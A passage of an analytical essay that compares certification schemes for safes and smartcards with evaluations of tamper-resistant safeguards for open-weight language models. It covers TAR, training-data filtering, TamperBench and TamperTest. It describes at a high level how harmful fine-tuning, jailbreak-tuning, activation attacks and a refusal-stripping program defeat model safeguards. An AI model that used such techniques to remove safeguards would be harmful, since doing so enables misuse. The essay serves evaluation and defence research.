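Evaluation also removes flaws before a product goes on sale, but outsiders rarely hear about them because the reports are confidential. The published attacks contain some evidence that the protections work. Roche tried to find a weakness in the main calculation behind the signature and failed. He also advised people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys rather than go without such a device, because the attack is difficult and the devices protect against phishing, which is much more common.

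We can't tell from these four cases how often certified products fail, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed. Thousands of other certified products have no well-known break, but that is weak evidence of security if no outsider has tried to break them. By 2008, manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of payment terminal in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues described their evaluation as the first open one of any of these terminals.

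One proposal would encourage more attempts to break certified products by offering a reward for every vulnerability found in equipment that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. Certification bodies would pay it, so they would lose money when they licensed careless laboratories. If nobody claimed a large reward for several years, that would also be some evidence that the product was hard to break.

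### Vulnerabilities found after certification

*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's cybersecurity agency, describes how the EU's certification scheme handles vulnerabilities found after a product is certified. A certificate typically lasts five years and covers one version of a product in one configuration. When a new vulnerability might affect the product, the certificate holder should start a reassessment to find out whether it applies, whether an attacker could exploit it, and how much attack potential that would take.

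If exploiting a vulnerability takes more attack potential than the certified level covers, the vulnerability counts as "residual" under the scheme and the certificate stands. For example, a flaw that only an attacker with high attack potential could exploit is residual at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5. EUCLEAK, with a rough score of 22 points, would not be residual at either level, so the developer would have to fix or mitigate it.

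The score does not reflect how much harm the flaw could do. A residual flaw in a card that opens an office door counts the same as one in a national identity card. A certified product can therefore have a known, serious vulnerability without breaking any rule.

A patched product is formally a different version from the one the laboratory tested, so the certificate holder, the laboratory and the certification body all have to do more work before a certificate covers it. When Roche published his findings in September 2024, he knew of no certification for Infineon's patched library. Until it was certified, customers who wanted the fix had to use an uncertified version. That is usually safer than using a certified version with a known flaw, but a customer whose contract requires certified products may not be free to do it.

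Public databases gained about 40,700 vulnerabilities in 2024, which adds to the work, although only a few would apply to any one product. Malacario and colleagues propose estimating attack potential automatically from the severity scores already in these databases. This could help separate urgent cases from minor ones, but severity scores were designed for a different purpose. If the estimate were too high, the scheme could treat a dangerous flaw as residual and leave the certificate in place.

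A product that fails its reassessment loses its certificate. This warns future buyers but does not repair devices already in use. A repair requires an update, but an old YubiKey cannot receive one, and a developer cannot force one onto copies of an open-weight model.

GCHQ could not withdraw the Ingenico terminal's certificate because it had never issued one. It said it would object to a false claim that a product was "Common Criteria Certified", but not to the words "Common Criteria Evaluated". Drimer and colleagues wanted certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and take action against anyone who used either phrase for a product that had not been fully certified.

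## Fine-tuning steps as a measure of resistance

Researchers who design safeguards for open-weight models often state how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstood, which serves as an informal time rating. They fine-tune their own model for, say, 500 steps and then test whether it has regained the dangerous ability. No certification body reviews the result, but if the researchers release the model, anyone can download it and repeat the test. Other groups have tested several of these safeguards, and most turned out much weaker than the original figures suggested.

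### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At the time, a handful of fine-tuning steps could undo most safeguards. TAR was designed to simulate such attacks during training and adjust the model until they stopped working.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training software then runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps and measures how much of the dangerous ability has come back. It uses this measurement to adjust the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. In the experiments on weapons-related knowledge, the software went through this cycle 750 times. It was looking for the weights θ that minimise

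λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe, and E is the average over simulated attacks. L_retain is low if the model still handles harmless text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. L_retain is necessary because a developer could otherwise make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random noise.

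How long the defence lasted depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the researchers trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again in the later ones, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. They switched to a measure that rewarded uncertain predictions on dangerous subjects, and the defence then held for the whole simulated attack.

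TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The biosecurity tests used 26 simulated attackers with different data and training methods, and each attack lasted 500 steps by default. The chemical security and cybersecurity tests used 24. Success was measured by the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with LLMU, an unlearning method that did better than the other alternatives after the attacks.

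| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | LLMU after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These are good results, especially as the test attacks were nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. But the figures after attack are averages, while European safe grades and smartcard scores depend on the easiest attack, because a real attacker needs only one method that works. An average of 35.2% in biosecurity could mean about four of the 26 attacks restored nearly all the knowledge and the others almost none. Tamirisa and colleagues do report that nearly all attacks left the score close to chance. They also report uneven resistance to some kinds of attack that TAR's training had not included, and thought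 later work could easily fix this unevenness.

TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting dangerous knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### Small changes in the test

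In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful text into random noise. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues summarise the results in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), changing the random seed, the training software, the format of the prompts or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests.

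The random seed is the most worrying item on this list. Software uses this number to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and changing it does not make the attacker more skilled or better equipped. If the result depends on the seed, two laboratories could follow the same instructions and give the same model different grades. An attacker can also try several seeds and keep the best result, so a tester should try several too and report the worst result for the defender.

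TAR may still have achieved something, but "withstood 500 steps" describes only a few particular runs of 500 steps, and a slightly different run might have succeeded. The paper that reported the next major result left TAR out of its comparison because TAR was delicate, took a lot of computation to run, and had damaged the model's fluency in earlier tests.

### Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data

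In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats in the first place. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The filter first checked each document against a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Nearly 92% of the training documents contained at most one of the terms and were kept without further checks. The strict version removed the rest. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep the harmless documents among them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

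The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference in their knowledge of biological threats should come from the filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, while blind guessing scores 25%. It therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also used a version in which the model judged each answer separately, without seeing the others. TAR's biosecurity scores came from the original benchmark, so part of any recovery there could be better test-taking rather than more knowledge of biology.

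The largest attack fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out of their training data. The attack took around 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

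The filtered models were still resisting when the test ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure is a minimum for this kind of attack, just as 30 minutes is for a TL-30 safe. O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably extract more from the models.

One paper compares its fine-tuning attack with those in ten earlier studies and finds that its own used the most distinct examples and the most steps, though it warns that such attacks are difficult to compare. The comparison measures how thorough the tests were rather than how strong the safeguards were, because researchers have no reason to continue to 10,000 steps if a safeguard fails after 50.

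This study also found that filtered models can use text they are given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models did well when they had a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a project that draws on dozens of papers.

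### Developers' claims and outside tests

Papers on new safeguards often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. As of March 2026, however, the most that outside testers had confirmed, as far as Casper and colleagues knew, was resistance to several hundred steps. Many safeguards had failed within dozens of steps, and those that lasted longer usually weakened the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

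The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because one figure is in examples and the other is in steps. An attack with 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps in batches of 8, but only about 310 in batches of 32. A developer who claimed resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who reported breaking the model after 400 steps might therefore both be right. Standard test suites could specify which unit to use.

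Units do not explain the whole gap. Qi and colleagues reached different conclusions about TAR and RepNoise when they varied the test. Developers also tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, which can make their figures too high even if they are honest.

The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also came from the team that built the safeguard. O'Brien led the work on filtering and Casper led the attacks, so the roles were partly separate, but the test was still internal. The team released the models, so others can try to break the safeguard in fewer steps.

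### Continuing the attack

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker simply trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR and RepNoise, and grouped them by their intended effect on the attacker. Some are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Others let it proceed but are meant to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the resulting harmful model is useless to the attacker.

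They argue that all fifteen defences depend on a limited picture of the attacker. For example, TAR simulates short attacks, and other defences protect the model only against small changes to its weights. Such a defence can fail when the released model sits on a nearly flat stretch, where each harmful fine-tuning step changes very little. The steps still move the model, and nothing keeps it on the flat stretch after release, so it eventually reaches a slope where the harmful ability returns quickly.

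To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. Every run went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, which took 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured the model at 21 points during the run. A separate AI model scored how useful the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1.

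In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest attack raised the harmfulness of the six defended models to between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The defences also did little to delay the increase. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

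"More harmful than at release" is a weak criterion, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the score of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was much weaker from the start, with an accuracy of 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. When VAA was used on another model, Qwen3, the harmful ability partly returned, while general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have gained little from that, so a tester has to measure general ability as well as harmfulness.

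The six defences attacked in the experiment did not include TAR or filtering of the original training data. The researchers ran each combination with only one random seed, even though Qi and colleagues had shown that the seed can matter. They also did not tailor the attack to any of the defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

They advise testers to keep measuring as the attack continues and to run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. They also cite an older rule from research on attacks against machine-learning systems, which is to double the length of the attack and check that it does not become more successful, because few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues similarly say of their own result that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more.

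Doubling the number of fine-tuning steps once may not be enough. Suppose that a model's harmfulness score is 0.05 after 500 steps, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.40 after 2,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would wrongly conclude that the defence was stable. It is safer to keep extending the attack until the score has levelled off over several doublings, or until the defended model is as harmful as the undefended one. If the tester's money runs out before either happens, the tester can accurately report only "at least this many steps".

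Developers can also simulate larger attacks during training, as *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes. This might well raise the number of steps an attacker needs. But the developer has to choose the length of the simulated attacks before release, and an attacker can then run a longer one.

### Removing refusals in minutes

All these tests assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had instead used a ready-made program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). This took less than ten minutes, with free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

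The headline mentions both companies, but the ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3. The report also describes harmful answers from an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, but gives no time for the alteration. The program's author said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, though the work itself may have taken less time. By his own count, people have used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times.

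Smartcard evaluators would count the ten minutes as exploitation time. The figure excludes the earlier work of finding the method and writing the program. For public safety, the ten minutes probably matter more than that earlier work, because anyone can now use the program, and people who download an already altered model need even less effort. However, the newspaper used a loose criterion for success. It showed that the model would answer, but not that its answers would help someone cause harm.

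Google called this kind of removal a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said it assesses its open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the refusals would last.

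Specially hardened models can fail in a similar way. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models protected by TAR and another defence without fine-tuning them, and raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR did better than the other defence in most of these tests, but a rating in fine-tuning steps would not measure resistance to this attack, because it involves no fine-tuning.

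### Refusal and missing knowledge

The evidence on refusals now looks very different from the evidence on missing knowledge. Nothing in the outside tests suggests that refusals in an open-weight model can delay a competent attacker for long. Unlearning seems to have much the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues argue that training a finished model rarely changes its underlying knowledge deeply, which would explain why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge so quickly.

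When a subject has been filtered out of a model's training data, O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text on it could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The WMDP benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of an attack. The obstacle might be fairly small for a well-funded group with its own biologists.

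Filtering works less well against propensities such as toxicity, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude, or willing to help with a crime, requires no precise facts. A model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text, whereas the details of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents. In the *Financial Times* report, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised the related concern that a model trained without dangerous material might not recognise malicious use.

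The case for filtering as a strong safeguard depends heavily on one set of fairly small models, which were less capable than other open models of the same size and were tested only with multiple-choice questions. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might need far fewer than 10,000 steps to learn a filtered-out subject. They might also infer some of it from harmless texts that the filter let through. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions. Until someone tests them, the 10,000-step result should count only for models of about 7 billion parameters.

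## TamperBench and TamperTest

Claims of tamper resistance are hard to compare when every research team chooses its own attacks, training data and scores. Casper and colleagues found little shared infrastructure for such tests. In 2026, two groups published test suites, TamperBench and TamperTest, to fill this gap. They are the nearest thing open-weight models have to a laboratory protocol, because each suite runs the same attacks on every model and scores the results the same way.

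### How TamperBench attacks a model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material. Two fine-tune it on harmless text, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last alters the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples and lasted at most 1,024 steps.

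Small changes in an attack can decide whether it works, as Qi and colleagues had found with TAR. The TamperBench software therefore tries each of eight fine-tuning attacks 40 times on each of 21 models, 6,720 runs in all, and uses earlier results to choose better settings for later runs. It does not do this for the ninth attack, because a single run takes seven or eight times as much computation. The results for that attack may well understate its strength.

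After each trial, the software gives the model harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. A second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1, depending on whether the first model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The score does not measure whether the instructions in an answer would work in practice.

For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result in which the model's loss of ability stayed within a set limit. A model's worst-case score is the highest harmfulness score among these results across all nine attacks.

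### The limit on lost ability

A trial counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. If a model answered 40% of the questions correctly before the attack, it must still answer at least 36% correctly afterwards.

Without this limit, the search would often choose attacks that severely damage the model's capabilities. One unrestricted attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score of the model Qwen3-8B by about 41 percentage points. The model no longer refused, and the judge rated its answers as harmful, but it probably couldn't have given anyone much practical help.

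Raising the permitted loss from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The accuracy measurement is noisy. For a model whose true accuracy is 40%, a 10% loss is 4 points, but on the test's 560 questions the model could easily score 2 points too high or too low by chance. An earlier version of the paper used only 140 questions, for which the typical error is about 4 points, as large as the permitted loss.

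MMLU-Pro also serves as a proxy for other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro scores did not track scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A rating for help with biological weapons would need a separate measure of those skills, because a model could lose them and still meet the general limit.

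### The results

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt.

The attacks did not cause all of this harmfulness. In the earlier version of the paper, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before any tampering. The score also depends on how well a model writes. In the Llama family, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher after tampering than the base versions, although both refused about equally often. The base versions tended to continue a harmful request as if it were an unfinished text, which made their answers less useful. A low score can therefore result from poor answers as well as from a strong safeguard.

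Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, and all five scored above 0.74 in the worst case. Their averages over the malicious attacks varied more. Under one of the two scoring programs, the undefended model averaged 0.76, a version with CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful requests internally, averaged 0.70, and the version with TAR averaged 0.41.

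TAR's lower average came with a large loss of general ability. The model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with at least 40% for the other defended versions. Formatting explains part of the gap, since the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers to multiple-choice questions, and a more lenient grader raised its score to 24%. The 10% limit doesn't capture damage from the defense itself because it compares the tampered model with the defended one, so an attacker only had to keep TAR's score above about 16%.

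Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences, with mixed results. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to about 8%. Ordinary training on CTRL's data did similar damage, so CTRL's method may not be the cause. RSN-Tune, which is meant to protect against accidental damage, showed no measurable benefit, even when they ran its inventors' code.

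None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were not clearly more resistant. The instruction-trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters averaged 0.74, 0.78 and 0.76 under malicious attack. Hossain and colleagues extended the tests to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the largest models. But their conclusion that refusals fail regardless of a model's family or size comes from the 21 smaller models.

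### Why the verdict on defences changed

The first version of *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, February 2026) named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. A workshop abstract with a similar title described Triplet as often the most robust defence and the best at preserving general ability. The later version of the paper, presented at a conference in August, concludes that current defences largely fail. Its summary no longer mentions Triplet, but CRL is apparently the same method, since it is trained with a "triplet" loss.

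Even in the first version, Triplet lowered the average score under malicious attack by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01. It made a successful attack harder to find without ruling one out, which helps somewhat against an attacker who tries once but very little against one who can try 40 times.

The later version also used stronger attacks. In the first version, one of the main attacks used 64 harmful examples, and jailbreak-tuning used about 100 mixed with harmless ones. Mixing in harmless examples makes sense for an attacker who has to get past a company's checks on training data, but nobody checks the data used to train a downloaded model. The later version gave each of these attacks 1,350 harmful examples.

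Triplet's advantage in the average score then shrank from 0.25 to 0.06, although the two figures may come from different scoring programs. The extra data probably explains much of the change. In a separate experiment on an undefended Llama model, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

If TamperBench had been a certification scheme, Triplet might have earned a good grade in February and a poor one a few months later, with no change to the defence. A grade from a suite like this would have to include the version of the test used.

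### Recording the whole attack

TamperBench scores a model after an attack ends. *TamperTest* describes a suite that also tests the model during the attack. Its software fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it at the start and after every 100 steps. It repeats this with four sets of training text.

At each step t, S(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and C(t) is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The overall score is the tamper resistance integral,

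TRI = (1/T) ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt,

taken from step 0 to the last step, T. The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores are all below 1, which implies it. Multiplying S by C means that a model can't get a high score by being safe but useless.

Suppose two models each start an attack with S = 0.7 and end with S = 0.3, while their general accuracy stays at 0.6. The first holds at 0.7 until step 400 and then collapses, while the second falls to 0.3 by step 100. A before-and-after test would give identical results for both. Interpolating linearly between measurements gives the first a TRI of about 0.40 and the second about 0.20. Repeated measurements also reveal temporary recoveries, which *TamperTest* found in some models. A single measurement during a recovery would make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

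The results for eleven models were as follows:

| Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

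LAT trains a model while disturbing its internal activations, and RR is a form of circuit breaking. LAT's lead over Llama 3.1 8B is only 0.005, and the two don't share a base model. Changing one setting of the attack moved Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.022, and each benchmark had only 100 questions. The order in the middle of this ranking could therefore easily change.

Phi-3-Mini surprisingly came first with no added defence. *TamperTest* suggests that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain the result. Under the formula, a model that never learned much biology also scores well, even if nobody tried to make it safe. This is reasonable if the protected asset is knowledge in the weights, but the score doesn't measure how much a defence adds.

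TAR came last in both the text and the table, although the text gives its score as 0.161. Its average "safety" was 0.917, so it got almost 92% of the biology questions wrong. Random guessing would get about 75% wrong, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. This fits what Hossain and colleagues found.

The two suites therefore rate the damaged TAR model very differently. It has a low average harmfulness in TamperBench, which reports the damage separately, but the lowest score in TamperTest, which includes the damage in the total.

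TamperTest does not search for the strongest attack, and it averages over its four sets of text, so its curve may show how well a model withstands a mediocre attacker. A better protocol would probably use TamperBench's search to find the most damaging attack and then record that attack from start to finish.

### The suites as certification schemes

Both suites supply several parts of a resistance rating:

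| Part | TamperBench | TamperTest |
|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Refusal of harmful requests | Ignorance of hazardous biology |
| Attacker tier | Accidental or malicious, with no levels of skill | Malicious, with no levels of skill |
| Attack budget | Up to 1,024 steps per fine-tuning run, usually with 40 trials | 500 steps per run, with no search |
| Success criterion | Harmfulness from 0 to 1, with no pass mark | TRI, with no pass mark |
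| Tested sample | 21 models, plus larger ones | 11 models |

Under the European safe standard, testers work until the hole reaches a set size and then calculate the effort it took. These suites instead stop after a set amount of effort and measure the damage to the safeguard. They set no threshold for when a safeguard counts as broken, so they produce no grades and no figure for how much work an attacker needs to break one. TamperTest comes closer because a tester could choose a threshold and look up when a model crossed it, though only to the nearest 100 steps.

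Neither suite converts its budget into money or labour. TamperBench's 40 trials are mostly what a smartcard evaluator would call identification, the work of finding an attack. Once somebody publishes the most effective settings, the next attacker needs only one run, but TamperBench has no separate score for that repeat attack.

Neither suite requires the tester to be independent of the developer. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI led the work on TamperBench, so the makers of Llama and Qwen did not grade their own models. But two of the TamperBench researchers, Simko and Jin, helped to invent one of the defences, CRL, which the first version apparently praised under the name Triplet. The later verdict went against CRL, which is reassuring, but a certification scheme would normally rule out this overlap.

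Anyone can write a new attack for TamperBench and submit the code for inclusion. The published instructions cover how to write the code, but not who decides whether an attack belongs in the standard test or when older models need retesting. Smartcard certification bodies, by contrast, revise their catalogue through a formal process.

The tests need new attacks. Kuo and colleagues, who got past two defences without fine-tuning, want tests to include a wider range of attacks, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that manipulating a model's prompts or internal activations takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. TamperTest uses only fine-tuning, and TamperBench's only attack without fine-tuning is the one for which no search was run. Neither has published results for the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which have some of the best evidence of resistance so far.

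In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain said that governments should assess and buy models using more rigorous evidence. A hospital could use TamperBench scores to compare two models of similar ability, but not to decide whether either was safe enough, because nobody has defined how safe a model must be.

### Defences built to pass the test

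A developer who knows the attacks and scoring in a public test could also produce a defence that does well on that test but fails if either changes slightly. TamperBench itself includes software that adjusts a defence to minimise the harmfulness score after an attack.

Hossain and colleagues tried this with two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR that simulates attacks of one step instead of 64. They ran 30 trials to tune each defence against a fixed, weakened attack. The tuned defences still failed against the strong attack. This is a fairly good argument for repeating the search on every model, since the search can then adapt the attack to the finished defence. A rich developer could tune a defence against the whole search instead of a fixed attack. Testing 30 versions of a defence against eight attacks, with 40 trials per attack, would take 9,600 runs, which is probably affordable for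 a small model.

Designing for a published test can be useful. A safe designed to resist the tools on UL's list does resist them, and a burglar needs money and practice to use different ones. Someone attacking a model can switch to different training text much more easily, so resisting a fixed list of attacks is weaker evidence of security for a model than for a safe.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models that resist manipulated inputs, has the same problem with its standard attack, AutoAttack. Its maintainers want each model's entry to reflect the best attack anyone has found, so they invite outsiders to design attacks against particular defences, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness. TamperBench could adopt a similar rule, under which a successful outside attack would lower a model's published score.

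Alternatively, a testing body could keep some attacks secret. Developers would find it harder to prepare for these, but outsiders could no longer repeat the whole test. Inviting outside attacks keeps everything public but works only if somebody attacks each model. An obscure model might keep a good score for years because nobody had attacked it.

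## What a rating for open-weight safeguards would have to specify

Neither TamperBench nor TamperTest specifies when a safeguard counts as having failed or what resources an attacker must spend to make it fail. Most of the older rating schemes specify at least one of these, and a rating for open-weight models could borrow from several of them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Protected asset | Attacker | Budget unit | Success criterion | Basis of the grade |
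|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL safe, TL-30 | Contents | Two testers with drawings | Minutes of work with listed tools | Open door or a hole of 6 square inches | Surviving a timed attack |
| European safe, EN 1143-1 | Contents | Testers, two at work at once | Resistance units | A block of set size fits through the hole, or the door opens | Lowest score of any attack tried |
| Smartcard, Common Criteria | Keys and PINs | Layman to experts in several fields | Points for time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment | Access to the asset | Cheapest successful attack |
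| Cryptographic module, FIPS 140 | Keys and passwords | Not specified | None | Varies by requirement | Protections present and working |
| Payment terminal, Visa's 2008 rules | PINs | Not specified | Dollars or hours | A working bug or defeated tamper detection | Meeting any one of four requirements |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Refusals of a hosted model | Low-effort user of a toolkit | Dollars | More than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain | Estimated cost of the first success |
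| *Deep Ignorance* | Ignorance of biological threats | The team that built the safeguard | Steps and tokens | None fixed | No grade |
| TamperBench | Refusals of an open-weight model | Careless or malicious user | Trials of limited length | None fixed | No grade |

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the only AI entry with both a threshold and a price, but it covers hosted services. A draft rating for open-weight models could combine a fixed threshold, as used for safes, with the smartcard rule that the least demanding successful attack sets the grade. It should probably list computation, data and labour separately, much as LPS 1175 lists the attacker's tools separately from the minutes of attack, because a single total would hide which resource an attacker is short of.

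### Naming the withheld capability

"Protection against biological misuse" is too vague to test. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, cover six topics, including virology and the editing of virus genomes. A model could do poorly on one topic and well on another. The developer would have to name a narrower misuse, such as planning and troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

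A rating would also have to specify the kind of model, because a good result for a language model trained on filtered data is little evidence about a protein model trained on filtered data. Some developers filter the training data of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes harmful knowledge that persisted in the hidden layers of biological models, where common techniques could recover it.

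### From exam questions to real help

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer, but someone working in a laboratory is more likely to need a complete procedure or an explanation of why an experiment failed.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes several tests that are closer to this. One consists of open-ended questions about experiments that went wrong. In another, the model writes a full protocol and a second model grades it out of 10, where a score below 5 means that an essential part is missing. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the grades.

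It also compared non-experts who used frontier models with non-experts who had only the internet. Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, if 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 34% of the model group would. This is much better evidence of real help than an exam score, but writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out.

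Even tests of the same general kind can give different results. Hossain and colleagues measured how much tampering raised models' scores on their harmfulness measure and on three other safety benchmarks. The increases on their measure correlated with those on the other three at 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71. Choosing a different benchmark could therefore change which of two models looks more resistant.

Multiple-choice scores are still useful as a first screen. A model that cannot pick the right answer from four is unlikely to write a good protocol unaided, so a score near chance is fairly good evidence that the knowledge is missing, provided the model answers in the required format. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could help with a weapon. A laboratory could run the cheaper multiple-choice test on every tampered copy and reserve the protocol test for copies that regain a high score.

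The second test would be hard to run on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions, because answering single questions did not require it. They also stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. The result shows how hard it was to restore a modest amount of knowledge. Filtering would remove far more knowledge from a frontier model, so there would be far more to restore.

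The rating also has to state the conditions under which testers run the tampered model. When AISI improved a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same success rate on cyber tasks. A tester with a poor scaffold could easily miss a capability that had come back. Access to documents makes a similar difference, because models trained on filtered data can still use a passage supplied to them. The rating should therefore give one result with supplied texts and one without.

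### A threshold for failure

For hosted models, AISI looks for attacks that extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would provide it. An open-weight rating could use the same comparison to define a recovered share,

R = (A − S) / (U − S),

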